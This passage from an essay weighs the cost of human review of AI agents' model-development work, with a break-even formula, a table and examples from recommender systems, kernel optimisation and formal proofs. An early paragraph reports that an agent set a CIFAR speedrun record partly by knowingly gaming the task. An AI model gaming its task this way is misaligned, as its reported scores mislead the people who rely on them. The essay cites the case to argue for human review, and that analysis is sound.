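These are good arguments against having a person approve every experiment, but they are much weaker against a final review, which happens far less often. YouTube's results do not show that the final review is unnecessary, because a person had seen the test results before every launch in the comparison. If reviewers pay too little attention, a company can ask them to make fewer decisions and give them better evidence for each.

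Human review is still needed when an agent scores well. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Claude Fable produced a record time for training a small image classifier. An audit after the run found that some of the speedup came from the agent gaming the task, partly knowingly, and people had to regrade much of the solution. The rest of the speedup was real, but the agent's own score did not distinguish it from the gaming.

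### When does a review pay for itself?

A human review is worth its cost if it prevents enough expensive mistakes. Suppose that a share *f* of finished models is faulty, automatic checks catch a share *a* of those, and a reviewer catches a share *h* of the rest. If the review costs *R*, it pays when a bad release would cost more than

*R* / (*f* × (1 − *a*) × *h*).

At LinkedIn, 16% of finished models failed the quality test, which gives a rough value for *f*. The other figures here are assumptions. If automatic checks catch 90% of the faulty models, 1.6% of all finished models are faulty but pass the checks. If a reviewer catches all of these and each review costs $500, review saves money when a bad release costs more than $500 / 0.016, or about $31,000.

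This assumes that someone reviews every finished model. If the reviewer sees only those that passed the automatic checks, there are fewer reviews to pay for, and the break-even cost falls to about $27,000. The result depends much more on how good the checks and the reviewer are:

| Faulty models that automatic checks catch | Remaining faults that the reviewer catches | Break-even cost of a bad release |
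|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | $6,250 |
| 90% | All | $31,250 |
| 90% | Half | $62,500 |
| 90% | One in ten | $312,500 |
| 99% | All | $312,500 |

An inattentive reviewer who catches one fault in ten raises the break-even cost tenfold. Improving the automatic checks from 90% to 99% has the same effect, but lets far fewer faulty models through. The faults that good checks miss are also likely to be the hard ones, so a reviewer probably won't catch them all.

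The 16% figure also has a weakness, because it counts only models that an automatic test rejected, and nobody knows how many of the others had faults that the test could not detect. A team can estimate *a* and *h* for its own process by planting known faults. *R* should also include the cost of delay and of good models that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

The same rule helps explain why companies have removed human review at some points and not others. A review before training mainly prevents wasted computing time, so a $500 review costs more than it can save if the training job costs less than $500, unless the code could do other damage. A review is more likely to be worth its cost before a job that occupies many GPUs for a day.

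A small test on users also lowers the cost of a mistake. Suppose a bad model would cost $1 million if all users had it for a week. Testing it on 1% of users for a week would cost about $10,000, which is below the $31,000 threshold, while the full release is far above it. On these figures, YouTube's arrangement, in which the agent starts the test and a person reviews the results before the release, makes sense. But this estimate holds only if the harm grows with the number of users. A model that leaks private data or gives one person dangerous instructions can do serious harm in even the smallest test.

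### Why mathematics needs less review

In mathematics, a program can do most of what a reviewer does. Once someone has translated a proof into a formal language, a proof checker verifies each step against fixed logical rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model did this translation for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

A person reviewing such a proof only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, and doesn't have to read the proof line by line to know that it is correct. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The reviewer's work stays the same however long or strange the agent's proof is.

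Some parts of model development come close to running without human review. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the low-level programs that run models on AI chips. The agent raised the number of requests that one advertising model could handle by more than 60%. Speed is easy to measure, and a program can compare the new code's output with the old code's on as many inputs as the team's compute budget allows. These checks don't prove that the outputs match on every input, but they leave little for a person to judge.

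A program can't settle whether a new recommender is better the way a proof checker settles whether a proof is correct. The recommender's test score comes from a sample of past behaviour, and next month's users may behave differently. Someone also had to decide whether to measure watch time, purchases or clicks. An automatic evaluator will accept a model that improves the wrong metric, just as a proof checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.
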